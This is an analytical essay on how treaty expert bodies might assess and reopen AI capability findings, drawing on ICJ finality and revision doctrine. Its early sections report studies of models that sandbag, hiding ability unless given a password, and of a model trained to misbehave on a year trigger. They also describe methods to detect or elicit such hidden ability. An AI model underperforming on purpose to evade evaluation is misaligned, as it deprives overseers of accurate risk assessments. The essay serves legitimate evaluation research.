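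Removing parts of a model supports the same inference. Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, compared four models under instructions to answer honestly and under an incentive to answer wrongly. They switched off a small share of the attention heads, the components that carry information between words, choosing those whose links to related heads had weakened most. In all 16 combinations of model and selection method, this recovered more ability than switching off the same number of heads at random. Accuracy under honest instructions never fell by more than 1.25 points. Switching off components adds no knowledge, so the recovered ability must already have been in the model.

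In practice, an evaluator needs full access to the model's internals, which a treaty body might not get. The evaluator also needs recordings of the model behaving honestly, to know what to copy or compare. Two to five pairs were enough for Le and colleagues, but an expert body that has never seen a model do a dangerous task may have no honest performance to record.

### When training teaches the skill

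Fine-tuning is still the usual way to look for a hidden ability, but it can teach the skill that evaluators meant to uncover, an error called over-elicitation. If evaluators take the higher score as proof that the model was already capable, they will reopen a finding that was correct.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a study by AISI with the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic, shows how hard it is to interpret a rise in scores. A red team prepared five models. Two of them, Cedar and Oak, imitated a weaker model on some tests unless they received a password, and the other three hid nothing. A blue team had to identify which models were hiding ability. When it could only read transcripts, vary prompts and inspect the models' internals, it classified one of the five models correctly. It was also confident that Cedar, which was hiding ability, was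 the only model fit for release.

The blue team then received permission to train the models, and training on a single correct demonstration raised Cedar's scores sharply. Taylor and colleagues later found that the same training restored the full performance of both sandbaggers. But it also raised some of the honest models' scores, and the blue team still judged only two of the five models correctly.

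One honest model, Baobab, improved on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, after one demonstration. A single demonstration is unlikely to have taught it much graduate-level physics, so over-elicitation seems an unlikely explanation. The demonstration may have shown Baobab how to lay out its reasoning or its answer. If so, the better score revealed an ability that ordinary prompting had missed, though Baobab had not been hiding it. An expert body in this position could say that the first score was too low, but it would have no grounds to accuse the model or its developer of concealment.

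How far evaluators can trust training depends on what they want from it. Redwood Research, a non-profit that works on controlling untrusted AI systems, argues in *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* that elicitation puts an upper limit on risk when evaluators replace the person or model they distrust with a stand-in that is at least as dangerous.

A team of testers can stand in for people who might misuse a model. A hundred full-time contractors are probably more numerous and more skilled than the lone attackers they represent, and they can read the same published research. The evaluators then need only compare the two groups' skills and labour. For a model that might behave worse in use than in testing, evaluators use a stand-in that they have trained from the same model to behave as badly as it can. Redwood calls the first approach "human-bounding" elicitation and the second "generalization-bounding"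 elicitation.

Both work only for a fixed situation, because no team can stand in for the whole machine learning research community as its methods improve. Redwood proposes rerunning the tests as methods change, provided the model stays secure on the developer's servers. This suggests a third way to describe an overtaken finding, which is that the experts may have bounded the risk correctly for the attackers and tools of their day, and then the tools changed. That description would not fit the 40-minute finding, because an attacker could have spent 50 million tokens on the day the experts published it.

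To address underperformance by the model itself, a developer has to argue that the model would also underperform on the training tasks, that training would penalise this, and that the penalty would remove the habit. These claims give evaluators a reason to use training tasks that closely resemble the test. But a model that trains on the test task may learn it from that training, so its success afterwards is weak evidence of what it could do before. Redwood's example is a model that learns to misbehave when a prompt mentions the year 2024, which is so easy that even GPT-2, an early and weak language model, could probably learn it.

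Training on tasks less similar to the test avoids over-elicitation but leaves sandbagging undetected. Taylor and colleagues found that training a model on tasks where it was not sandbagging did nothing to bring out the ability it withheld elsewhere. Greenblatt and colleagues similarly found little benefit from training on subjects that the lock did not cover. So evaluators who suspect concealment have to train on tasks similar to the test, where over-elicitation is most likely.

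Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers do this anyway. That is sensible if the aim is a safe upper limit, because over-elicitation then errs on the side of caution. But without further checks, it is a poor way to show that an earlier finding was wrong.

### Checks an expert body could run

One check is to measure how much task-specific data the improvement needed. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) explains why this amount also matters for safety. An ability already in the model may take little data and computing power to bring out, so people with few resources could do it. If someone has to teach the ability, the barrier is higher and easier to predict.

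Counting examples is crude, because some examples carry more information than others. Donoway and colleagues propose a measure in bits, which they call excess description length (EDL):

EDL = Σ ℓᵢ − n × L

Here ℓᵢ is the model's loss on training example i just before it trains on that example. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct answer. There are n examples, and L is the average loss on fresh questions after training. The difference is roughly the amount of generally useful information the model learned from the data.

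Suppose two models both start with a surprise of 3 bits per answer and finish, after 1,000 examples, at 0.2 bits. Tests before and after would show the same improvement. The first model drops to 0.2 bits after one example, so its EDL is 3 − 0.2 = 2.8 bits. The second improves steadily, with an average surprise of 1.6 bits, so its EDL is 1,000 × (1.6 − 0.2) = 1,400 bits. The first model seems to have mostly had the ability already, while the second seems to have learned it from the examples.

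The measure depends on the training method as well as the model. Donoway and colleagues show in toy cases that one well-chosen example can remove a lot of uncertainty about an underlying rule, so a simple skill can be new to the model and still appear to take little training, as with the 2024 trick. They also show that learning the expected format produces a brief early gain unrelated to any new ability. An expert body would have to choose a cut-off, preferably by calibrating it on models whose abilities it already knew.

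Another check is to give the same scaffold to a weaker model. Suppose a scaffold raises a frontier model's score on a set of hacking tasks from 20% to 70%. If it also raises a much weaker model's score from 10% to 60%, most of the gain probably comes from the scaffold, and the result is little evidence about the frontier model itself. If the weaker model's score rises only from 10% to 15%, the frontier model's gain evidently depends on something the weaker model lacks.

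It would be a mistake to treat the whole 50-point gain in the second case as revealed ability. Without the scaffold, the frontier model scores 10 points higher than the weaker model, and the scaffold adds 5 points to the weaker model's score. Those differences account for 15 of the 60 points between the weakest combination and the strongest. The other 45 appear only when the frontier model uses the scaffold, so they can't be attributed to either one alone. Goemans and colleagues expect such combinations to become more important, because complex scaffolds can yield more when the model inside them is more competent.

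The puzzle games provide a real but loose example. ARC Prize (2026) gave first place in a mid-year round of its open-source competition to The Duck, an entry by Tufa Labs that pairs a small open-source model with a harness for running Python. The harness turns the state of the game into Python variables, which the model explores by writing code. Because the model is small, its win suggests that the harness contributed a good deal. To measure how much, an evaluator would need to run the same model without the harness and a frontier model with it.

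An expert body should also check whether a tool solves the task by itself. When ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra, it also ran the model in another harness, PRO-LONG, which let the model run its own code in an isolated environment. ARC Prize says these results show "the combined performance of the model and its tools", partly because its human testers had no code interpreter or scratch pad.

That is a good reason not to compare the PRO-LONG results with human scores, but it doesn't show that the harness added the ability. The harness gave Astra a place to run code, and Astra wrote the tools itself during the test. In a maze game with guards and moving patrols, it started with a program for finding its way, wrote others for combat and for the patrols, and then wrote one to check its predictions against what happened in the game. If ARC Prize had put a finished maze solver in the harness, the same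 score would have reflected its programmers' work much more.

Evaluators can check whether a method reveals an ability or adds one by listing everything in the starting set-up and asking what each item could do without the model. They can then replace the specialised items with plain ones and rerun the test. They also need to read the records of the runs, because the list can miss help that the model finds along the way. The coding agents that downloaded official fixes from GitHub, for example, started with only ordinary network access.

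These checks can disagree. A cyberattack tool might be useless to a weak model, which suggests that it reveals an ability, but also contain the exploit the whole attack depends on, which suggests that it adds one. The expert body would have to explain which fact it found more important and why, and two reasonable bodies might differ.

### Whether the difference should matter

There is a strong case for ignoring the distinction. People set capability thresholds because they fear what somebody might do with a model, and an attack does no less harm because half the skill lay in the scaffold. Goemans and colleagues report that developers are moving towards this view, increasingly asking what an actor with given resources could elicit from a model over a given time rather than looking for the model's absolute limit. If a free scaffold now takes a cleared model past the two-hour line, the risk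 has gone up whether the scaffold revealed the ability or added it.

But if every kind of help counts, crossing the threshold no longer reveals much about the model. An expert hacker with a private collection of unpublished exploits could take many harmless models past two hours. Restricting all of those models would mostly affect people who had done nothing dangerous, and it might not even reduce the danger, because the hacker could switch to another model. Limiting the test to realistic attackers helps a good deal, since most of them have no such collection. The problem remains, though, when a tool is cheap, public and equally effective with models that nobody would think of restricting.

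The distinction also affects who should carry the new duties. Goemans and colleagues argue that when a system greatly increases a model's capabilities, the company that built the system is best placed to take at least some of the responsibility. That seems right where the ability is largely added, for example by a specialised hacking product. Where the product only gave the model more time or let it keep its notes, the model's developer could have done the same before release and has less reason to object to taking on the duties.

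So the attacker's view seems better for deciding what precautions a model needs now, but judging past decisions still requires distinguishing revealed from added ability. Suppose experts clear a model in January, and in March somebody publishes a new scaffold that takes it past the two-hour line. A treaty could impose its duties from March, whether the scaffold revealed the ability or added it. The experts would have to decide whether the ability was already there only if someone wanted to treat the January clearance as a mistake, for instance to penalise the developer for a release in February.

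## What does it mean for a finding to be final?

A developer accused of releasing a dangerous model in February can reply that experts cleared it in January and the matter is closed. Courts accept this kind of argument under the principle of *res judicata*, but only on certain conditions. Judges developed those conditions for disputes between two sides, and it is not clear that a capability finding is such a dispute.

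### What courts protect

The International Court of Justice (ICJ) decides disputes between states, and two articles of its Statute reflect the principle that a decided claim cannot be brought again. Article 59 makes a decision binding only on the parties and only in that case. Article 60 makes a judgment "final and without appeal", though either party may ask the Court to explain what it means. The ICJ's *Question of the Delimitation of the Continental Shelf between Nicaragua and Colombia* (2016) requires three things to match before an old judgment blocks a new claim: the parties, the object (what the claimant asks for) and the legal ground for the claim.

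Suppose the treaty in the two-hour example has a tribunal, and state A asks it to declare that state B broke the treaty by allowing the February release. If A loses and asks again on the same ground, all three elements match and the tribunal must dismiss the request. The ruling would not block a complaint from state C, because the parties would differ, or a complaint from A about a later release, because the object would differ.

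Even a perfect match is not enough, because the Court must also have decided the point. The ICJ stated this rule in *Application of the Convention on the Prevention and Punishment of the Crime of Genocide* (2007). Bosnia had accused Yugoslavia, later Serbia and Montenegro, of breaching the Genocide Convention, and in 1996 the Court had ruled that it had jurisdiction. *Res Judicata in the ICJ's Genocide Case* (2009) recounts that the accused state at first maintained that it had inherited the old Yugoslav federation's UN membership. It later argued that it had not been a member, so the Court had never had jurisdiction over it. In a separate case in 2004, the Court had concluded that the country was not a member in 1999. In 2007 the Court nevertheless treated its 1996 ruling as final, and found that Serbia had failed in its duty to prevent genocide at Srebrenica.

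*Joint Dissenting Opinion* (Yusuf, Cançado Trindade and colleagues, 2016) quotes the two reasons the Court gave for the principle of finality. The first is that legal relations can be stable only if litigation ends, and the second is that a party that has won an issue should not have to argue it again. Neither reason depends on the original judgment being right, so finality protects mistaken judgments as well as sound ones, and courts accept this.

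They have not accepted it without exception. *The International Court of Justice's Jurisdiction to Review Its Judgments* (Mujuzi, 2025) reproduces Danish and Swedish proposals from 1920 for the Court's predecessor. Both made judgments final but allowed reconsideration if a new fact came to light. That exception survives in Article 61 of the present Statute.

### Whether finality reaches an expert finding

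*Res judicata* would probably not apply to the 40-minute finding itself, so the experts could test the model again the next day. An expert body that measures a time horizon is not choosing between two sides, and its finding has no claimant, claim or legal ground to compare with those of a later case. The finding could still become final in other ways.

The treaty might simply make findings final. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea does something similar for the limits of the continental shelf, the seabed over which a coastal state has rights. Every coastal state has a shelf out to 200 nautical miles, and some can claim more if the edge of the continent extends further. A state claiming more sends its data to an expert commission, which makes recommendations. Limits that the state sets on the basis of those recommendations are "final and binding". Nicaragua told the ICJ that a state unhappy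 with the recommendations can make a new submission. An AI treaty could copy this arrangement, but its findings would be final because the drafters chose to make them so, not because of any general principle.

A tribunal might also rely on the finding. If it accepts the 40-minute estimate and dismisses A's complaint, A cannot bring the complaint again. It is less clear whether the tribunal has also settled that the model falls below two hours. Finality normally covers only the formal ruling at the end of a judgment, but Yusuf and colleagues note that the Court has extended it to reasons that are "inseparable" from the ruling or essential to it. The 40-minute estimate would arguably qualify, though it would still bind only A and B.

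This could produce an odd result, in which the experts now put the model at 4 hours while B keeps a judgment based on the earlier figure of 40 minutes. Both can stand because the tribunal decided whether B had broken the treaty in February, while the experts are advising on what precautions the model needs now.

### Nicaragua v. Colombia

In most cases, then, the treaty itself would have to specify how final a finding is. One difficulty would be how to treat a conclusion that a party failed to prove something, a question on which the ICJ split evenly.

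Nicaragua first sued Colombia in 2001, over territory and sea boundaries in the western Caribbean, according to the ICJ's *Summary of the Judgment of 19 November 2012* (2012). During the case it added a claim that its continental shelf extended far enough to overlap with Colombia's, and asked the Court to divide the overlap equally. It had sent the expert commission only "Preliminary Information", which by its own admission fell short of what the Convention requires. Colombia called the material "woefully deficient". Nicaragua then proposed that the Court instead define the boundary in words, as the median line between Colombia's 200-mile zone and the outer edge of Nicaragua's shelf, and leave others to locate that edge later.

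In 2012 the Court refused both requests. It wrote that Nicaragua had "not established" that its shelf reached far enough to meet Colombia's, and ruled that it "cannot uphold" the claim.

Nicaragua completed its filing with the commission in June 2013 and sued again that September. Colombia had given notice that it was leaving the treaty that gave the Court jurisdiction, but the notice did not take effect for a year, so Nicaragua was in time. Colombia objected that Nicaragua had tried and failed to prove its case and now wanted "another chance".

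In March 2016 the judges divided eight to eight on this objection, and the President's casting vote let the claim proceed. The ICJ had to decide whether the 2012 judgment had dismissed the claim for lack of evidence or had declined to rule because Nicaragua had not met a procedural requirement. The prevailing judges concluded that the Court had declined to rule. The parties had argued at length about the geology in 2012, yet the judgment contained no analysis of it. Nor had the Court decided what legal test a state must meet to prove a longer shelf. It had stressed the missing filing, which Nicaragua had since made. On this reading the Court had never decided the claim, so *res judicata* did not bar it.

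Seven of the eight judges on the losing side, including Yusuf, wrote the joint dissent. They read "not established" as "not proved". They pointed out that the Court had used "cannot uphold" to reject claims in earlier cases, including Iran's complaint about American attacks on its oil platforms, and that it had said so when it intended to let parties return. They argued that the Court would not have needed to reject the fallback separately if the missing filing had been the obstacle. They also wrote that "one cannot knock at the Court's door a second time", since in their view new evidence did not make the claim a new one.

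The dissenters seem to have the better reading of the words, and their point about the fallback is hard to answer. The best evidence for the other side is that the Court did not discuss the geology at all, since a court that dismisses a claim for lack of proof usually explains what was wrong with the proof. The dissenters replied that the Court need not mention every piece of evidence it weighs.

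Reopening the question took Nicaragua almost ten years and did not change the outcome. In July 2023 the Court rejected all its submissions, holding that a state's continental shelf beyond 200 miles cannot extend into the area within 200 miles of another state (DEHUKAM, *International Court of Justice delivered its judgment*, 2023). Under that rule, the quality of Nicaragua's survey data did not matter.

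### "Not established" and "not shown to be above"

The Court's phrase in 2012 closely resembles "not shown to be above", the weaker kind of below-threshold finding. Courts normally treat even such a modest conclusion as final, so a claimant who fails to prove a claim loses it for good. The dissenters made this point, and the prevailing judges avoided that result only by concluding that the Court had not ruled on the claim.

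A developer could use this against anyone who wanted to revisit the 40-minute finding, arguing that the experts tried to show that the model was dangerous and failed. The parallel is uncomfortably close, because Nicaragua's evidence improved between the two cases while its seabed stayed the same, just as evidence about a model can improve while its weights stay the same.

The argument is weaker than it looks because courts make a failure of proof final for reasons that do not apply to model testing. A claimant chooses when to sue, has every reason to present its whole case, and bears the loss if it does not. Experts test a model when a developer submits it, using whatever methods exist at the time. If they miss something, the loss falls on the victims of a later attack, who had no part in the test. It is hard to see why those people should lose their protection because a laboratory stopped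 testing at 2.5 million tokens.

A finding that the model was shown to be below the threshold has a better case for being treated as final, because the experts would have had positive evidence for it and would have decided whether the model reached the threshold. A new method could still prove them wrong, but a challenger should have to address the evidence they relied on.

The case also shows that an institution can misjudge how clear its own words are. Most of the judges in 2016 had been members of the Court in 2012, yet they divided evenly over what it had decided then. An expert body could avoid this by stating which questions it had answered and which it had left open. For example, the finding "Not shown to reach two hours at 2.5 million tokens" leaves the result at 50 million undecided, so under the 2007 rule there is no final finding about that result.

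### Reliance, harassment and scarce testers

The most persuasive reason for a treaty to protect its findings is that people rely on them. Once experts clear a model, the developer signs contracts, other companies build products on it, and governments may use it in hospitals or ministries. If the clearance could be withdrawn at any time, all of them would invest less or charge more for the risk.

The argument from reliance is strongest for past actions. If the experts cleared a release in January, penalising the developer for releasing in February would punish it for believing them. The argument is weaker for future obligations, since a developer that has to add safeguards in June keeps what it earned in the spring. Reliance also has to be reasonable. A developer that could see the success rate still rising at 2.5 million tokens had fair warning that the estimate might not last.

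A state could also use reopening to burden a competitor, demanding a new test of its model whenever somebody published a new scaffold. Each demand would take up the developer's staff time and perhaps require further access to the model's weights. Repeated testing makes a false positive more likely. Suppose a model is just below the threshold and each retest has a 5% chance of putting it over by luck. After ten independent retests, the chance that at least one has done so is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. A persistent rival would therefore have a good prospect of getting a model restricted even though it is below the threshold. Evaluators can limit this risk by pooling the results of repeated runs with the same method instead of acting on the highest.

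But rivals also have the strongest motive to find an ability that the experts missed, while a developer has little to gain from proving its own model dangerous. A rule that shut rivals out would lose some of the most determined testers. Limits on repeat requests would deal with the abuse with fewer drawbacks than making findings completely final.

Retesting is limited more by a shortage of skilled testers than by the cost of computing. If a body had cleared 40 models and one promising new method appeared each month, retesting every model with every new method would take 480 runs a year. At roughly $3,500 a run, the figure that AISI's costs imply, that comes to about $1.7 million. But that many runs would overwhelm a small institute that had to check each set-up and read the transcripts.

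It could retest only the models that came close to the threshold. That would save a lot of work, but the original scores don't reliably show which models are close. The model in the two-hour example first scored a third of the threshold, so a sensible official might well have left it off the list.

### How a wrong clearance differs from a wrong boundary

Stability can justify keeping a boundary that the Court drew in the wrong place, because fishing fleets and oil companies on both sides know where it is. But a final, mistaken clearance of an AI model gives certainty only to developers. Attackers are not bound by the treaty and can raise the token budget whatever the experts concluded.

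Opponents of finality add that a clearance tends to become less reliable with age, because weights last while elicitation methods improve. This is true of any model whose weights people can still obtain. In practice the risk may shrink, because attackers will usually prefer a newer and stronger model to an old one that needs elaborate software. But if a treaty succeeded in keeping the strongest models under tight control, the best cleared models would become the most attractive ones left, and more people would work on getting extra capability out of them.

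The remaining argument against finality is that a wrong clearance can cause severe harm that nobody can undo. Severity alone doesn't settle the matter, because reopening has costs and may come too late. A rough test is that a body should reopen a finding when

p × (r × H − D) > T

Here p is the chance that a retest will correctly overturn the finding, H is the expected harm if a dangerous model stays cleared, r is the share of that harm the treaty can still prevent, D is the disruption to people who relied on the finding, and T is the cost of the retest.

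Suppose, using invented figures, that a retest costs $100,000 including staff and has a 5% chance of overturning the finding, which would cause $20 million of disruption. Reopening is then worthwhile if the preventable harm, r × H, exceeds $22 million. Only $2 million of that threshold comes from the cost of testing ($100,000 / 0.05), so on these figures reliance on the finding is a much better argument for finality than scarce testing capacity.

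The result also depends heavily on r. A 1% chance of a $10 billion attack is an expected harm of $100 million, which easily justifies a retest if the developer runs the model on its own servers and can restrict it that day. If the developer has published the weights, new duties might prevent only a tenth of the harm, or $10 million, and the same calculation no longer justifies reopening. The fact that publication can't be undone is therefore a stronger reason to test carefully before releasing the weights than to reopen the finding afterwards. Even then, a retest can be worth paying for as a warning, because a bank that learns a public model can manage four-hour intrusions has time to improve its defences.

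## Would the International Court of Justice's revision rule reopen a capability finding?

Courts that protect final judgments usually allow them to be reopened in narrow circumstances. Article 61 of the ICJ Statute lets a state ask for revision of a judgment when it discovers a decisive fact that neither it nor the Court knew when the judgment was given. The jurist Brant traces the wording to a clause in the Hague Conventions of 1899 and 1907, which predate the Court. A drafter who wanted capability findings to be firm but still open to revision might well copy Article 61.

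Article 61 applies only to the Court's judgments, so suppose the treaty in the two-hour example adopts the article word for word, with the expert body in place of the Court. The experts clear the model in January based on the 40-minute estimate, the developer releases it in February, and another team publishes the 4-hour estimate in June. State A then asks the experts to revise their finding.

### The conditions and the four cases

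An application under Article 61 must meet all of these conditions:

- The applicant has discovered a fact.
- The fact is "of such a nature as to be a decisive factor".
- Neither the Court nor the applicant knew of it when the Court gave judgment.
- The applicant's ignorance was not due to negligence.
- The applicant files within six months of the discovery and within ten years of the judgment.

The Court reconsiders a judgment only if it first finds the application for revision admissible. It rejects an application that fails any one condition. The parties can't waive the conditions by agreeing that the judgment should be revised.

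Four applications show how the rule works.

| Applicant | What it said it had discovered | Outcome | Time from filing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tunisia, 1984 | Exact coordinates of a Libyan oil concession | Inadmissible, unanimous | 16 months |
| Yugoslavia, 2001 | That certain treaties had not bound it in 1996 | Inadmissible, 10 votes to 3 | 21 months |
| El Salvador, 2002 | Scientific evidence that a border river had moved, and copies of old records | Inadmissible, 4 votes to 1 | 15 months |
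| Malaysia, 2017 | Colonial documents about a disputed island | Withdrawn by agreement | 16 months |

No state appears ever to have won revision under Article 61. The Court has rejected three applications, all as inadmissible, so it has never explained what a successful one looks like.

### The fact must already have existed

In April 2001, Yugoslavia asked the Court to revise its 1996 ruling that it had jurisdiction over Bosnia's genocide claim. The United Nations had admitted Yugoslavia as a new member in November 2000, and Yugoslavia first argued that this admission was the new fact. At the hearings it argued instead that the admission had "revealed" two older facts, namely that in 1996 Yugoslavia had not been a party to the Court's Statute and had not been bound by the Genocide Convention's clause on jurisdiction.

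The Court rejected both versions. In *Application for Revision of the Judgment of 11 July 1996* (2003), the majority held that Article 61 covers only a fact that existed when the Court gave judgment and was discovered later. An event several years after the judgment does not qualify, whatever its legal consequences. The majority regarded the two "revealed" facts as legal consequences that Yugoslavia was trying to draw from the later event.

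State A faces a similar choice. If it presents the June test as the new fact, it loses, because nobody had run that test in January. It would do better to argue that the model could already complete two-hour tasks in January if given 50 million tokens, and to offer the June test as proof.

Yugoslavia's failure with the same argument does not give the developer a very convincing reply. Yugoslavia's legal position in 1996 depended on how the United Nations treated it at the time, and a decision in 2000 could not change that retroactively. A model's weights are a file, and anyone who runs the same file in June learns something about what it could do in January.

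The argument is harder to make about an added ability. Suppose the 4-hour result had depended on a specialised scaffold that somebody wrote in March. State A could say that the model would already have reached 4 hours in January with such a scaffold, but on that reading the condition excludes nothing. An expert body that followed the Yugoslav ruling would find that the weights existed in January without the scaffold. The rule would therefore suit revealed abilities and leave out most added ones.

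### A new method as fact or as evidence

El Salvador's case is the closest analogy to a new test method. In 1992 a chamber of the Court fixed El Salvador's border with Honduras along the present course of the Goascorán river. El Salvador had argued that the river had suddenly left an earlier course, which would have kept the border there under the law it relied on. The chamber said there was no scientific evidence for the earlier course El Salvador described.

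Ten years later El Salvador returned to the Court with a technical report on the geology and hydrology of the delta. El Salvador argued that nobody could have carried out such studies before 1992, partly because of the state of science and technology at the time. Honduras objected that the report was not a fact, and that a state may seek revision when it discovers a new fact but not when it finds better proof of something it has already argued. El Salvador answered that evidence can itself be a fact, and cited the drafting history of the rule and an arbitral award from 1922.

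The International Court of Justice's *Application for Revision of the Judgment of 11 September 1992* (2003) leaves this disagreement unresolved. The five judges who heard El Salvador's application assumed that the alleged facts were new and rejected it on another ground. In a later filing, published as the International Court of Justice's *Application for Revision* (2017), Malaysia concedes that the Court has not fully explained what "fact" means, but infers a broad meaning from the judges' readiness to examine El Salvador's documents. That inference seems generous, since the judges examined the documents only on the assumption that the alleged facts were new. Malaysia also hedged by presenting each of its own documents both as a new fact and as evidence of an underlying fact.

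State A could copy Malaysia and plead the 4-hour result both ways. It would still have to answer Honduras's objection, which is more damaging for capability findings than it was for the river. The experts in January asked whether the model could reach two hours. If the June test only supplies better evidence on that question, then by Honduras's argument State A has discovered nothing new. Every capability finding answers that same question, so this reading would treat almost every elicitation discovery as mere evidence, and Article 61 would almost never apply.

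The opposite reading is more sensible, because "the model can complete two-hour tasks" was already true in January, though nobody knew it. The cases neither rule out this reading nor adopt it, so a treaty that used the word "fact" without defining it would lead to years of argument about its meaning.

### Whether the fact would have changed the result

El Salvador lost because its evidence did not matter to the 1992 judgment. The chamber had rejected its claim mainly because El Salvador had itself treated the river's existing course as the border in negotiations in 1880. The judges held that even if the river had jumped to a new course, the decision would stand because it rested on a wholly different ground. El Salvador had also found, in a Chicago library, further copies of a 1790s naval chart and of the report of the expedition that made it. These differed from the versions the chamber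 had seen in details such as handwriting, spelling and the placing of titles, but they put the river's mouth in the same place.

Tunisia asked the International Court of Justice to revise its 1982 judgment dividing the seabed between Tunisia and Libya. The Court had partly followed a line at about 26 degrees east of north that both countries had seemed to respect when they granted oil concessions. Tunisia later obtained the exact coordinates of one Libyan concession, whose edge ran at just under 25 degrees. In *Application for Revision and Interpretation of the Judgment of 24 February 1982* (1985), the Court accepted that with these coordinates it might have worded its judgment more precisely. But the line had rested on several considerations, including the shape of the coast, and the Court would still have drawn it in the same place. It unanimously rejected Tunisia's request.

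The 4-hour estimate looks decisive by this standard because it is above the two-hour line. A smaller gain, say to 90 minutes, would not be decisive. State A would then be in Tunisia's position, with a more accurate figure that doesn't change the result.

The 4-hour figure might also not be decisive if the experts had given a second reason for clearing the model. For example, they might have found both that the model fell short of two hours and that the developer's controls would stop anyone from using it for long attacks. If either reason was enough alone, disproving one would leave the clearance in place, just as the original judgment stood in El Salvador's case. An expert body bound by Article 61 could therefore make its findings harder to reopen by adding grounds to them.

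The rule would also be hard to apply because the new estimate is uncertain. The 4-hour figure rests partly on estimated human times, and if those are wrong, the real horizon could be as low as the line. Under Article 61, the Court can open revision only by a judgment that expressly records that the new fact exists and is decisive enough to reopen the case. Experts applying this rule to a model would have to confirm the 4-hour ability before agreeing to reexamine the finding, which would leave little to do in the second stage.

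### What the applicant should have known

Tunisia also failed because it could have had the coordinates all along, and this reason matters more for AI. Libya had published the decision granting the concession in its official gazette in 1968, though without the coordinates. Its petroleum regulations gave the public access to a register and maps, and a firm of consultants had obtained the details in 1976. Tunisia said it had asked Libya for the information without success, which Libya denied. The Court held that even if that was true, Tunisia should have used other lawful means to get the information. This was especially so because Tunisia had protested in 1976 that the concession lay on its own continental shelf, and a state that makes such a complaint should find out exactly where the concession is.

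If the model was already on sale in January, State A could have bought access and run the test with 50 million tokens at little cost. If State A had been warning publicly about the model's hacking skills, it also had a clear interest in running the test. It would then probably lose under the Tunisian standard, however dangerous the model is.

In the example, though, the developer released the model only in February. State A had no way to test it before the experts made their finding, so it has a good answer to the charge of negligence. Malaysia had a similar advantage, because two of its three documents, from British archives, became public only after the 2008 judgment that awarded the island of Pedra Branca to Singapore.

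The experts had the model and stopped at 2.5 million tokens while its success rate was still rising, though they had the means and good reason to continue. Their carelessness would not stop State A from applying. The English text of Article 61 is ambiguous about whose negligence counts, because it uses the phrase "such ignorance" just after mentioning both the Court and the applicant. The French text is clearer because it refers to fault "de sa part" (on its part), which most naturally means the party's part. The judges in Tunisia's case also examined only what Tunisia could have done.

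The negligence condition would matter if the experts were treated as the applicant. Article 61 has no provision for a court to revise its own judgment unasked. If a treaty added one but kept the negligence condition, the experts could not correct the findings they had tested most carelessly, and the victims of a later attack would again suffer for it.

The developer might also argue that the ability was not really unknown. The Court treats itself as knowing every fact established by the material before it, even if its judgment does not mention the fact, and the January records showed a rising curve. In Tunisia's case, the judges thought that Tunisia must already have known that the concessions overlapped to some extent, but they accepted that the exact coordinates might be a new fact. Similarly, the experts knew in January that more tokens would help, but not that they would take the model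 past two hours.

The developer's private knowledge would not block the application. Malaysia suspected that Singapore had known during the original case about one of the documents, a telegram from Singapore's colonial governor, but under Article 61 only the Court's and the applicant's knowledge matters. If the developer had privately run 50 million tokens and not disclosed the result, State A could still apply, though the developer could not later use that result to seek revision itself.

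The conditions on existence and negligence are hard to meet together. The older and more familiar a method was in January, the easier it is to show that the model already had the ability, and the harder it is for an applicant to explain why it did not look. If the method was invented in March, the applicant has an excellent excuse, but the developer can argue that the method supplied the ability. A discovery easily meets both conditions only if the method is new and adds no ability of its own, or if the applicant had no access to the model. The first group is fairly small, and would include discoveries made with a new way of prompting or with the steering technique that makes a model use knowledge it was withholding.

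### Deadlines

El Salvador filed its application one day before the ten-year limit expired, which Honduras called procedural bad faith. Malaysia searched the British archives from August 2016 to the end of January 2017 and filed on 2 February, within six months of starting its search. The judges have not yet had to decide exactly when a discovery happens. Libya argued that Tunisia had known the coordinates for more than six months, but the Court had already found Tunisia negligent and did not rule on that argument.

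The date of discovery is hard to fix in elicitation because evidence tends to accumulate. State A might get a 90-minute estimate in April, suspect in May that a larger budget would cross the line, and confirm it in June. A cautious lawyer would count the six months from April. Six months is ample time to write an application once the 4-hour result exists, so the limit would mostly bar governments that withheld a result. An intelligence service might withhold one while using the model for its own operations. Barring State A as a punishment would not help the public, since the model would remain cleared.

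A ten-year limit on revision protects a border well but would hardly protect a developer, because few models stay in serious use for nearly that long. It could still matter for published weights, which nobody can recall. Neither the Statute nor the Court's Rules mention extending the deadline, but Mujuzi argues that the Court could do so under its inherent powers. The International Court of Justice's *Application for Revision of the Judgment of 23 May 2008* (2018) records that Malaysia gave notice of the withdrawal of its application on 28 May 2018, five days after the ten years had ended, so without an extension it could not have applied again. The judges never ruled on whether its documents met the conditions for revision. According to The Jakarta Post's *Malaysia drops island case against Singapore at top UN court* (2018), the Court cancelled two weeks of hearings that were due to begin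 on 11 June.

The Court's slowness would be a bigger problem than either deadline. It took 15 to 21 months to reject each of the three applications it decided, and in that time it ruled only on admissibility. If State A applied in June and waited 15 months, it would learn in September of the following year whether the experts would reconsider the finding. By then, attackers would have had the cleared model for 19 months, and the developer might already have replaced it.

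### Which discoveries would pass

The table applies the conditions to discoveries made after a finding, using the reading that the decided cases suggest. It assumes that the expert body accepts an ability as a "fact" and that the applicant files in time.

| Later discovery | Likely result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| More tokens take the model past the threshold; the applicant had no earlier access | Passes | The ability existed and the applicant could not have found it |
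| The same result; the applicant could have run the test before the finding | Fails | Negligence |
| More tokens raise the estimate, but not past the threshold | Fails | Not decisive |
| A newly invented prompt or steering method takes it past | Passes | The method reveals an ability |
| Evidence that the model was deliberately underperforming | Passes | The ability existed and was hidden |
| The original harness deleted the model's reasoning | Depends | Negligence, if the applicant could have checked the settings |
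| Heavy fine-tuning or restricted data takes it past | Usually fails | The ability came later |
| A specialised scaffold written after the finding takes it past | Usually fails | Same reason, unless plain tools would have done as well |

The rule would not prevent a finding from being reopened because of sandbagging. A model that hid an ability in January already had it then, and an applicant could hardly be called negligent for missing what the experts also missed. The risk of over-elicitation would, however, make the case difficult to prove.

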